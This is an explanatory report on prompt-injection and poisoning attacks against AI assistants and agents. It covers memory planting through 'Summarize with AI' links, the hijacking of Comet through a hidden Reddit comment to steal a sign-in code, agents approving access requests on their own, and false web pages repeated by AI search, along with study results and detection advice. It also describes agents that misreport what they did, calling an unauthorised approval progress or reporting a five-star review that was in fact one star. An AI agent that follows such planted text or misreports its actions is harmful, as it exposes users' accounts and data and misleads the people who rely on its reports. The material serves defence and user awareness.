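Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's assistant and asks it to summarize the page. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different requests, from 31 companies, that also told the assistant to remember the company, typically as a trusted source. The companies came from 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the trend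 to free tools for adding these buttons, which their makers advertise as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the note. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Thirty-one companies is also weak evidence for Microsoft's view that the technique is already widespread, although a search of email links would miss buttons whose links nobody had emailed.

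### From a button to a biased recommendation

Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks one of these buttons on a blog post and, weeks later, asks her assistant to compare cloud providers for a large contract.

Like the link in Reprompt, the button opens the real assistant with a request already filled in, which most major assistants allow. The button mentions only a summary, but the request also instructs the assistant to remember one provider as the best.

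Her browser opens the assistant, where she is already signed in, and puts the request in the box where she would normally type. If the assistant waits for her to press "send", she can still read the request and delete it. The security company Tenable found that in 2025 ChatGPT submitted the request as soon as the page loaded (*OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, 2025). Tenable reported this in April, and the problem persisted after OpenAI's first fix. In July OpenAI said it had added protection against automatic submission, based on information the browser sends about where a visit came from.

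The assistant then processes the whole request as if the finance chief had typed it, so training against planted instructions gives little protection, as with SearchLeak. Because assistants with a memory are also supposed to save things when the user asks, it stores the note beside her job title and preferred report format.

When the finance chief later starts a new conversation and asks about cloud providers, the assistant adds its stored notes to the context, including the statement that one provider is the best. It may then name that provider first or describe it more favourably. The note could also affect what the assistant looks up. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search. By the time she reads the detailed comparison, she has forgotten about the blog post.

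Microsoft did not measure how much a single note changes a recommendation. The effect is probably largest for open questions with closely matched options, such as which invoicing tool a freelancer should use.

### Marketing and malicious use

Every case Microsoft found involved a real business, not hackers or scammers. Microsoft compares the practice to adware and to tricks for ranking higher in search results. The buttons offered only a summary, so people who clicked them weren't told that the assistant would also be asked to remember the website. A marketer could argue that this is no worse than asking for a bookmark, but people know when they add a bookmark.

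The harm depends on what the entry promotes. Several requests promoted health or financial sites, where biased advice can do serious harm. One promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site. Microsoft also points out that many of the sites have comment sections. An assistant that treats a site as authoritative may give strangers' comments there the same weight, so a company's self-promotion could help a real attacker.

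OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, and by May Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, had planted false memories in it. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes doing this through a shared Google document, an uploaded image and a web page. The document worked well. Each line of the list planted in it became a separate memory, and Rehberger could add dozens at once or delete everything stored. The web page worked only some of the time. OpenAI closed his report as a "model safety issue", not a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because the entries affect every later conversation.

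In June he sent OpenAI a more serious version. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a stored instruction that made ChatGPT's Mac app send every later message and reply to his server. The data left through an invisible image, the same channel that EchoLeak used. OpenAI closed that channel in September 2024, but a website or document could still plant memories.

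OpenAI also gave ChatGPT's web browsing to a separate model that had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how researchers got round this by making the browsing model pass instructions on to ChatGPT. A hostile comment on a popular site could then change the ChatGPT memories of anyone who asked for a summary of the page. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable wrote its advisory. OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that Rehberger also got past the defences of Google's Gemini.

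In January 2026 the security company Radware published *ZombieAgent*, which describes attacks on ChatGPT. One version needed no click, but for the version that altered memory, the victim had to share a file with ChatGPT once. Instructions in the file stored two standing rules in ChatGPT's memory: carry out instructions from the attacker's email before answering any message, and save any sensitive information the user mentions. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking memory in chats that had already used a connector, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. The news aggregator Particle.news reports in *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* that OpenAI responded by limiting which links from emails ChatGPT may open.

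Limits on links and images stop an assistant from sending out stolen data, but they don't block a planted recommendation, which works without sending data anywhere. Radware showed this too, by altering a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

### What a worker could notice

The earliest sign is in the link. Hovering over a "Summarize with AI" button shows its address, and Microsoft's researchers suggest looking there for words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Hovering doesn't work on a phone.

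The request is easier to read in the assistant's box. If the assistant waits for the user to send it, this is the best moment to stop, because nothing has happened yet. If the assistant runs it at once, the text should still be at the top of the conversation, and a sentence about remembering a company is a clear sign of tampering to someone who only wanted a summary. Unlike with Reprompt, a late discovery still helps, because deleting the note protects every later answer.

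The next possible sign is a message that the assistant has saved something. In 2024 ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated", which Rehberger called the main indicator that something unwanted might have happened. Copilot shows the same words today. The notice also appears when the assistant saves something harmless, and Rehberger found that models sometimes use their tools for no reason. The notice is worth opening to see what the assistant stored, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

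An assistant may save information with little notice. Claude saves topics on its own, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* mentions a notice for each saved item only when the subject is sensitive, such as health or religion. Microsoft's help pages are inconsistent about Copilot. Microsoft says in its instructions for managing memory that Copilot asks before saving something that seems important, but says on a page about personalisation that Copilot saves key information automatically.

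The last sign is that the assistant keeps recommending the same thing without giving a reason. This is weak evidence, because an assistant may also repeat a name because the product is good, many reviews mention it, or a web page it consulted contains false information. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain its choice and give references. The references are more useful than the explanation, which the model writes with the planted note still in its context.

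A better check is to ask the same question without memory. ChatGPT and Copilot offer temporary chats (in ChatGPT the user must also choose "Unpersonalized" before starting), and Claude users can turn memory off before the first message. Gemini has a "Try without personalization" option that regenerates an answer, but in early 2026 Google listed it only for some personal accounts, so many workers won't have it. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a worker should ask a few times. If the favoured company appears with memory on and rarely with it off, the stored notes are worth checking.

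### Reviewing and deleting stored memories

The assistants from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all let users see at least part of what the assistant has stored. The details below come from the companies' help pages, including Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Assistant | What the user can review | What this can miss | What to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary of what it remembers, or on some accounts a list of saved memories | Details left out of the summary | The memory, the chat it came from, and any file or connected app that contains the same information |
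| Copilot | A list of saved memories | Details it infers from past chats | The saved memory, then the inferred details by switching off personalisation from chat history |
| Gemini | A list of saved instructions | Insights it draws from past chats | The instruction, or for an insight the chat it came from |
| Claude | A list of topics, which Anthropic says covers everything in its memory | Past chats, which Claude can search separately | The topic, because deleting the chat leaves it in place |

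Workers can identify planted entries better by their content than by whether they remember creating them. Microsoft advises deleting any entry the user does not remember creating, but this would also remove many harmless notes that assistants save on their own. A note that the worker prefers Excel is reasonable because it describes the worker, but a note that a certain company is the best source on payroll software is an opinion about someone else, and does not belong there unless the worker holds it.

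ChatGPT's memory has become harder to check in this way. In 2024 it kept a list, where a planted note would have been a separate item. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the company's 2026 move to a system that builds memories in the background from many conversations and shows the user a summary, which OpenAI acknowledges may omit details. ChatGPT also lists sources under some personalised answers, such as a past chat or an email, but OpenAI warns that these may not include everything that shaped the answer. Where the option exists, switching back to the older list makes individual saved memories easier to see.

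Gemini users have a similar difficulty, because they can't easily tell which chat to delete if they don't know which one produced an unwanted insight. Gemini usually labels answers that used saved information, but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is sometimes wrong. Android Authority found an unreleased "Personal snapshot" feature in Google's app that asks Gemini what it knows about the user, so the answer would be another summary by the same assistant.

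Turning off an assistant's memory may not delete what it has already saved. Copilot keeps its saved memories when the user turns the feature off, and Claude keeps them if the user chooses "pause" instead of "reset". Copilot also restores details inferred from past chats if the user turns that setting back on within 30 days. In ChatGPT, choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place.

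Company records may not show changes to an assistant's memory. Microsoft says that memory actions in Copilot create no entries in its audit log, although administrators can search and delete what a user's Copilot has stored. Anthropic does not log individual members' changes to Claude's memory. A worker who finds a suspicious entry should copy its wording and take a screenshot before deleting anything, including the chat, which may contain the request that planted it. The IT team can then search emails and Teams messages for similar links. Reporting the entry quickly helps because Microsoft's published searches go back 30 days at most.

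## A web page that took over a browser assistant

An agent can act before the worker has decided anything, whereas a planted memory can bias a recommendation but still leaves the worker to decide what to buy. In July 2025 researchers at the browser maker Brave found that a comment on a public web page could make a rival's browser assistant open the user's mailbox and give away a sign-in code.

Comet, a rival to Brave's browser, is made by the AI search company Perplexity. Its assistant answers questions about the page on the screen and can also open other pages, click and type. Brave was building a similar assistant and comparing its design with competitors' products, so it had a commercial interest in the result. But Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days.

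*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes a demonstration in which instructions were planted in a comment on Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can comment. The comment was behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. When the user clicked the button for summarising the page in the Comet browser, Comet sent part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the planted instructions.

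After the first click, the user did nothing more. The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then started a new sign-in with that address, which made Perplexity email a one-time code. Because the user was already signed in to Gmail, the agent could open the mailbox and read the code. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could read them and take over the Perplexity account.

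Chaikin and Kaul Sahib say attackers could use the same method to reach bank accounts and company systems, though they did not demonstrate this. A one-time code works by showing that the person signing in can read the mailbox, so it is weak evidence of who is signing in once an agent can read the mailbox too.

### Perplexity's fixes and later attacks on Comet

Perplexity made its first fix two days after Brave's report, much faster than Microsoft repaired EchoLeak. Brave tested the fix the next day and found it incomplete. Another test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. It then added a note to the published report because further testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave's researchers later found similar weaknesses elsewhere. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, OpenAI adopted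 several of their recommendations in its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

In October and November 2025 the security company Zenity Labs reported another way to hijack Comet. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* describes an invitation that showed ordinary meeting details, with the planted instructions far below them. When the user asked Comet to deal with the appointment, the agent searched the user's computer and sent files to the attacker. The user still received the expected reply, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026).

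In a second version, the agent opened the user's account with 1Password, a service that stores passwords, and could take it over completely. 1Password's browser extension stays unlocked for up to eight hours by default, so the agent did not need the master password.

Perplexity responded with a rule in the browser's code that stops the agent from opening files on the user's computer. The user can still open them, but no request or planted text can make the agent do so, as the researchers explain in TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked*. Such a rule is more dependable than training a model to be suspicious, but it blocks only the actions it names. The Decoder notes that some of the other protections work only if the user changes a setting. In June 2026 another security company, LayerX, bypassed the safeguards of several AI browsers, including Comet and Atlas,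 according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Why the usual separation between websites fails

Browsers keep websites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. A page's origin is the combination of its protocol (http or https), host name and port number. A script on one page cannot read data from a page with a different origin, so a malicious page in one tab can't normally read the Gmail inbox in the next. The policy doesn't stop a person from copying a code out of Gmail and pasting it into Reddit, because the person has chosen to do that.

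An agent moves data the way the user would. It opens Gmail with the user's sign-in, keeps what it reads in its context, and later types it into another site. Each step looks like a normal visit from a signed-in user, and no script crosses from one site to the other. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib call the usual protections "effectively useless" here.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) compares the agent to a "confused deputy", an old idea in computer security. The original example was a program that had permission to write to a billing file and also let its users choose where to save their results. A user who named the billing file could make the program overwrite it. With a browser agent, the user's sign-in provides the permission and the web page determines the target.

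Wang, Chen and colleagues built imitation websites to test this in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026). An agent first did a harmless task on a page with private information, such as a bank or airline account. It then did another task on a page resembling a site such as Reddit or GitHub, where the researchers had planted instructions to reveal what it had just seen. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers removed the planted text, agents that visited the two pages in turn leaked nothing.

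These rates are high partly because the private data was already in the agent's context, whereas Brave's agent had to fetch it. OpenAI shut down Atlas in 2026, according to *Apple sues former partner OpenAI*, so the Atlas result is for a product people can no longer use.

Wang and colleagues also built a defence that labels data with the site it came from and asks the user before the agent writes that data into a different site. In their tests with a modified version of BrowserOS, it stopped every leak and slowed the agent by 2% to 6%. The defence relies on the user to answer correctly.

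### Personal agents that shop and send email

Agents of this kind are now available outside experimental browsers. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots agents to more subscribers, in competition with Meta's Muse (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Fortune). Dots can sign in to websites with passwords stored in services such as 1Password, and US subscribers can authorise them to buy things (dpa-AFX, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation*). Muse can shop, fill in forms, plan trips and send email (Engadget, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

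Both agents work on their own computers in the cloud. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated machine with its own browser, and says each user decides how much access the agent gets. Using a separate machine is close to Brave's recommendation to keep agent browsing apart from ordinary browsing. It protects accounts that the user has never connected, but an agent with access to a mailbox and the web still combines the three abilities that made EchoLeak possible. Dots can also work on the user's own computer, if the user allows it.

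The companies have added limits. Meta says Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, but Engadget found that by default it asks before only some actions. OpenAI lets users set rules for Dots, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, demonstrated a spending cap, according to Infobae's *Cuál es la diferencia entre los asistentes ChatGPT, IA Dots de OpenAI* (2026). When a Dot starts research on its own, it can only read until a later action passes the normal permission checks. Infobae also reports that Meta has fixed a flaw, found by a security researcher, that let an attacker take control of Muse.

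### How often attacks on agents succeed

The public contest run by Gray Swan gives the best comparison between models. The rates below are the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Maker | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% |

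*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* also reports low rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. A model's maker and training mattered more than its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, for example, scored similarly on a hard science test but had very different rates in the contest.

In the scenarios closest to Brave's demonstration, an agent operated a screen by looking at it and clicking. Attacks there succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16.2% of attempts and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 1.1%. Even when the success rate per attempt is low, a persistent attacker can get through. Contestants eventually beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

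The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation before writing their text and knew which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off any extra filters. The models are from 2025, and newer ones resist better. When the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

### Signs that a hijacked agent can leave

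An agent that takes actions usually leaves more evidence than an assistant that only writes answers. The clearest sign of an attack is a visit or action that the task did not require. Summarising a Reddit post doesn't require Gmail, so a user who saw Comet open the mailbox had good reason to stop it. OpenAI is adding a view to Dots that shows what the agent is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished, and lets users stop tasks (Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Workers can check this view when something seems wrong, though few will watch it all day.

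Stopping a task may not remove everything the attack left behind. Engadget reports that users can't delete a Dot's memories individually and must delete the whole Dot to clear them, so a planted note would be hard to remove.

This sign is weaker when the harmful action resembles the task. In one contest scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker wanted the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out. In another, the user asked for a five-star product review, and the attacker wanted the agent to post a one-star review but report that it had posted five stars. An activity list would show an email agent handling email, or a shopping agent posting a review. The user would have to open the message or the review to find the problem.

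Sent messages and public posts are worth checking for the same reason. Brave's attack left a reply on Reddit that the user had not written, and probably an email containing a sign-in code that the user had not requested. These signs would have helped little unless the user noticed them quickly, because a thief can use a code within minutes. An agent that controls a mailbox may also be able to delete what it sent. Zenity's attack on files left nothing in the sent folder, because the data went out in requests for web pages. A strange message can also result from vague permissions rather than an attack.

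The most useful sign is a request for access that the task doesn't need, because it can appear before any harm is done. An agent asked to summarise a document has no reason to connect a new app to the user's account, change who can see a folder or open a password manager. Such access can outlast the task. If the agent has already connected an unfamiliar app, the app should appear in the account's list of connected apps, where the user can remove it.

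### When the agent clicks "approve" itself

An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse an action before it happens, so it is the best opportunity to stop a hijacked agent. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend showing one immediately before an agent sends any email. But a prompt protects the user only if the user is the one who answers it.

Hossen tested this in June 2026 with agents built on an open-source browser tool and two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the agent was asked to summarise the next steps from a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page made approving an outside app's access request look necessary to finish the work. The agent followed the link and pressed the approval button on a genuine consent screen on a different site. In another scenario, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup tasks, and a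 planted note gave an outside address to receive the account's billing events.

The agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs. When Hossen replaced the planted note with a harmless one, they did so in none of 92. After Claude Haiku 4.5 was warned that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. With the same warning, only 1 in 10 succeeded on an earlier version of the pages, which labelled the attacker's text as untrusted. A defence can therefore look much better in a test than it would on an ordinary web page.

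The test server never asked for a password or other confirmation at the approval step, and each scenario had only one main wording of the note, so the perfect success rate applies to these pages and not to browser agents in general. On the earlier pages, GPT-5.4 approved the request in only 4 of 10 runs.

Hossen then had the service decide whether to allow each request, instead of leaving that to the agent. The service checked each request against a list of what the user's task had named, which was fixed before the agent read any page. It rejected the unauthorised requests in all 70 attack runs and allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. Workers can't install this protection themselves, because the service has to provide it and needs a reliable record of the user's task.

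In the runs without this check, the agents described the approval as progress in their final reports. One agent wrote that it had opened the access review, approved it and so removed the obstacle. A worker who read this carefully could have noticed that a request for a summary had ended with a new app gaining access. With the check in place, the agent's final answer recommended approving the request in 49 of 53 runs of the access scenario. A worker who followed this advice would grant the access that the service had just refused to the agent.

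### When the user clicks "approve" without reading

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how people who make software handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

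This is approval fatigue, in which frequent requests lead people to approve without thinking. Salerno and colleagues cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests are probably legitimate, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but people who approve almost everything get little practice at refusing.

About 77% of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Two thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, and 59% said they would never let an agent see email or other personal information. The respondents were volunteers who work with software, and they were describing their own habits, so these figures probably overstate how careful the average office worker is.

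Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured decisions directly in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted instructions lead the agent to put the raw invoice data in a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

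Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups and showed each group a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
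| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, plus a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped, but even with the best prompt, volunteers let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people. The volunteers also knew they were there to review requests, and half of those requests were unsafe. A worker who sees one unsafe request among hundreds of harmless ones would probably do worse.

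A single click can also approve more than the user intends. Gadget Flow's *OpenAI Dots vs. Meta Muse* describes a man selling equipment on Facebook Marketplace who chose "Allow Always" instead of "Allow One Time" when Muse asked for permission. He expected to approve each offer himself, but Muse gave a buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived, replied that he was at home, although he was out. No attacker was involved, but a hijacked agent could also have replied without asking him again.

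Spending half a minute on every prompt would cancel much of the time an assistant saves. It is more realistic for workers to give one-at-a-time approval to actions that send something out, spend money or give someone new access, and to refuse any the task didn't call for. The assistant's explanation that the work can't continue without approval may come from the page it has just read. The worker can open the service directly, see who is asking for access, and check with a colleague who knows whether the app is needed.

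## A false web page repeated by AI search tools

An AI assistant that searches the web may repeat a false claim it finds there as fact, so a web page can mislead it without containing instructions like those in the comment that hijacked Comet. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a test of this in February 2026.

Germain spent about 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website, according to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026). He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. He also listed invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the ranking. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become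 the World’s Best Anything* reports that Gemini's answers copied the page almost word for word. Some answers suggested that the article might be a joke. After Germain added a sentence stating that it was not satire, the chatbots treated it as serious, according to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione*.

Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Gizmodo points out that it may have been more discerning or just slower to find the page. Claude may also not have searched the web. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the Shift* that Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave no links for most factual and shopping questions until they told it to search.

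In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls Google and OpenAI telling him that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo tried the question, AI Overviews no longer named him and ChatGPT listed hypothetical champions. When Gizmodo pressed for real information, ChatGPT called the story misleading and linked to later discussion of the hoax, so press coverage may have helped correct the answers as much as any repair did. Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police who were good with hula hoops. When the Scientific American host searched for it during the interview, AI Overviews described the made-up officers as real.

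On 15 May 2026, Google changed the definition of spam in its search policies to include attempts to manipulate its AI answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). Ticong (2026) notes in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google described the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced.

### Why little-discussed topics are easiest to capture

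When a question calls for recent or obscure information, the assistant sends a query to a search engine. It typically receives a list of titles and short extracts, opens some of the pages and adds their text to its context. The model then summarises the text in a few paragraphs, usually with links. An attacker who gets a false page onto that list can mislead the assistant without planting instructions or having access to the model's training data.

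AI summaries leave out clues that readers would normally use to judge a source. Anyone who visited Germain's website would have seen that a reporter had ranked himself first. An AI answer gives the same ranking in the neutral wording of Google or OpenAI. Ticong reports that Lily Ray, the search consultant who told Germain about the trick, said Google used to offer ten links to compare but AI gives only one answer.

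On a popular subject, an AI search tool can draw on many accurate pages and on what its model learned in training, so a false page has less influence. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of that training by giving GPT-4o extracts from web pages and asking it to rank well-known things, such as family cars, or obscure ones, such as family law firms in Toronto. When they swapped the names of two candidates throughout the extracts, candidates moved by an average of 2.6 places in the well-known rankings and 4.6 in the obscure ones. The model relied more on the extracts when it had learned less about the subject in training. Almost nobody had written about reporters eating hot dogs competitively, so AI tools had little besides Germain's page to draw on.

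The page didn't need to be especially persuasive either. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered questions after reading a short passage. A relevant false passage cut accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points in every model and task, and its length and writing style made little difference.

A model may not use accurate pages even when they are available. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) asked six OpenAI models 587 questions about an artificial web of 15,476 articles on invented subjects. In half the runs, they put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could still read all the accurate articles. It searched and opened pages about as often as in the other runs, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same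 search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, but this group was small and knew the subjects were invented. The models date from 2025 or earlier and had only basic instructions, so current products may do better.

A false claim can also become harder to displace over time. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published her own article naming herself as the hot dog champion, but the AI tool she tested still named Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because his claim had by then appeared in several places, including his BBC article explaining that it was false.

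### Fake customer-service numbers

Criminals can use the same weakness to get their own phone numbers shown to people looking for help. In July 2026 Marcia Hannon had to change flights for six travellers in their 70s and 80s after Swiss International Air Lines altered a connection. The number on their tickets no longer worked, and she waited over an hour in the airline's online chat behind 47 other people, according to The Points Guy's *The surprising new way scammers are fooling Google* (2026). She searched Google and called the number it showed for the airline, and someone answered immediately.

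The man offered to change the tickets and refund the old ones. He emailed her a credit card authorisation form with the Swiss logo, and moments after she signed it, American Express alerted her to a $4,500 charge. The merchant was Whop, an online marketplace with no connection to the airline. American Express had marked the charge as suspicious and did not approve it.

Hannon did not remember which website the number came from, and may have found it in ordinary search results. Michelle Couch-Friedman, who investigated the case for The Points Guy, ran similar searches and found scam numbers in AI Mode, Google's conversational search tool. For problems with Swiss flights, AI Mode recommended a "Primary US escalation line" and advised callers to ask for a "tier-two agent". The source was a hacked fertility clinic website. Other fake numbers came from files that criminals had put on the websites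 of universities and a US government health office, because Google tends to give .edu and .gov addresses more weight. Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google’s AI Search Results To Target Travelers* (2026) reports that one fake Expedia number came from spam hosted on Google.com, although Google states that its spam policies also cover its own sites.

An earlier victim, Alex Rivlin, did identify an AI Overview as the source of the number he called, Android Authority reports. He wanted to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise. The fake agent knew the price and pick-up points of the company's shuttles in Venice and offered to waive the fee, according to Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number*. A caller could easily take this knowledge as proof that the agent was genuine. Another person, who thought they were calling the Indian delivery service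 Swiggy Instamart, became suspicious when the agent asked them to share their screen and accept a payment request (Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*).

Google told The Points Guy that it was still strengthening its systems against spam. It had earlier said it had added safeguards to AI Overviews, and encouraged people to check phone numbers with further searches, according to The Indian Express' *Fake customer care numbers may appear in Google AI Overviews, warns report*.

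### What the sources behind an answer can reveal

Most AI search tools put links beside their answers, but people rarely open them. Chapekis and Lieb found in 2025 that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary (cited in *User First Intelligence*, 2026). The links can still help a worker judge an answer, though several apparent warning signs are also common in legitimate answers.

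The hot dog answers originally relied on a single page, but how unusual this is depends on the tool and the question. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) and *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) counted the sources in AI answers and got very different results, probably because they used different questions and collection methods.

| Tool | Average sources per answer in *Synthetic Sources?* | Average pages per answer in *What Drives AI Citations?* |
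|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| Copilot | 8.4 | Not tested |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | None in 96% of answers |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 10.1 |

One source is sometimes enough, as when a supplier states its own prices. A long list of sources is not necessarily safer, because scammers post the same phone number on review sites and message boards until it looks well established. It is more useful to check whether the sources learned the fact separately, since ten websites repeating one press release are only one piece of evidence.

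A better reason for caution is that the source profits from the claim. Many companies publish lists of the best products in their field with their own at the top, and Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list in about 44% of cases. Gizmodo describes a brand of cannabis sweets that got AI tools to repeat its false claim that the sweets were "free from side effects". But honest answers also often cite companies' websites. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models and found that about 21% led to company websites, with little variation between models. A company is a good source for details such as its opening hours, but a poor one for whether it is better than its rivals.

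The sign that the airline numbers were fake was that they came from a fertility clinic's website, which has no connection to airlines. A worker can often spot this kind of mismatch from the website's name without opening the page. Looking for a profit motive would not have exposed the numbers, because a fertility clinic gains nothing from publishing them.

A citation that doesn't support the sentence beside it is weak evidence of an attack, because such citations are common. Seo and colleagues found that 30.6% of citations distorted their source, with rates from 12% to 45% depending on the model. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives a lower figure of 11% for Google's summaries, partly because it checked each claim against all the cited pages together. About 7% of the claims appeared in none of the cited pages, but some of these were probably correct, such as weather forecasts that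 Google takes from its own data feeds.

Correct answers often fail this check too. Oumi, an AI company, found that AI Overviews were right about nine times out of ten. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers after Google moved to its Gemini 3 model, up from 37% with Gemini 2.

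Germain's page would have passed, though, because it contained exactly what the chatbots repeated. Opening the link still helps because it shows who published the claim. When Couch-Friedman opened the file on the government website, she found a mass of keywords that looked nothing like a cruise line's help page. The criminals had written it for Google's software and hoped that people would not look. Other links led to an error message because the website's staff had deleted the planted page, but Google was still showing the number.

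The most useful sign that a phone number is wrong is that it doesn't appear on the company's own website. Swiggy states on its site that it has no official customer-care phone lines, but Tech Edition (2025) found that AI Mode listed three numbers as contact options. One was a genuine number for the service that signs up Swiggy's business partners, but it was the wrong one for customers. The other two were in no official directory.

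A number missing from a company's website isn't proof of fraud either, because AI tools also make ordinary mistakes with phone numbers. The marketing agency Seer Interactive reported a 36% error rate in *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, but it advises companies on AI search, so it is not a neutral source. Companies may also leave a direct line or regional office off the site. But a worker can decide not to call the number without knowing why it is missing.

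The company's official contact details may also be out of date, as Hannon found. People are probably most likely to try a search result when nobody answers the official number. The US Federal Trade Commission recommends contacting an airline through its own website or app, or speaking to its staff at the airport. At work, a contract or an old invoice from the supplier usually has a number too. Typing the company's web address or using a saved bookmark is safer than following a link in the AI answer.

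### Why a second AI tool is a weak check

A worker who doubts an answer may put the same question to another assistant. In Germain's test, checking Gemini's answer with ChatGPT would have seemed to confirm the false ranking, because both tools had found the same page.

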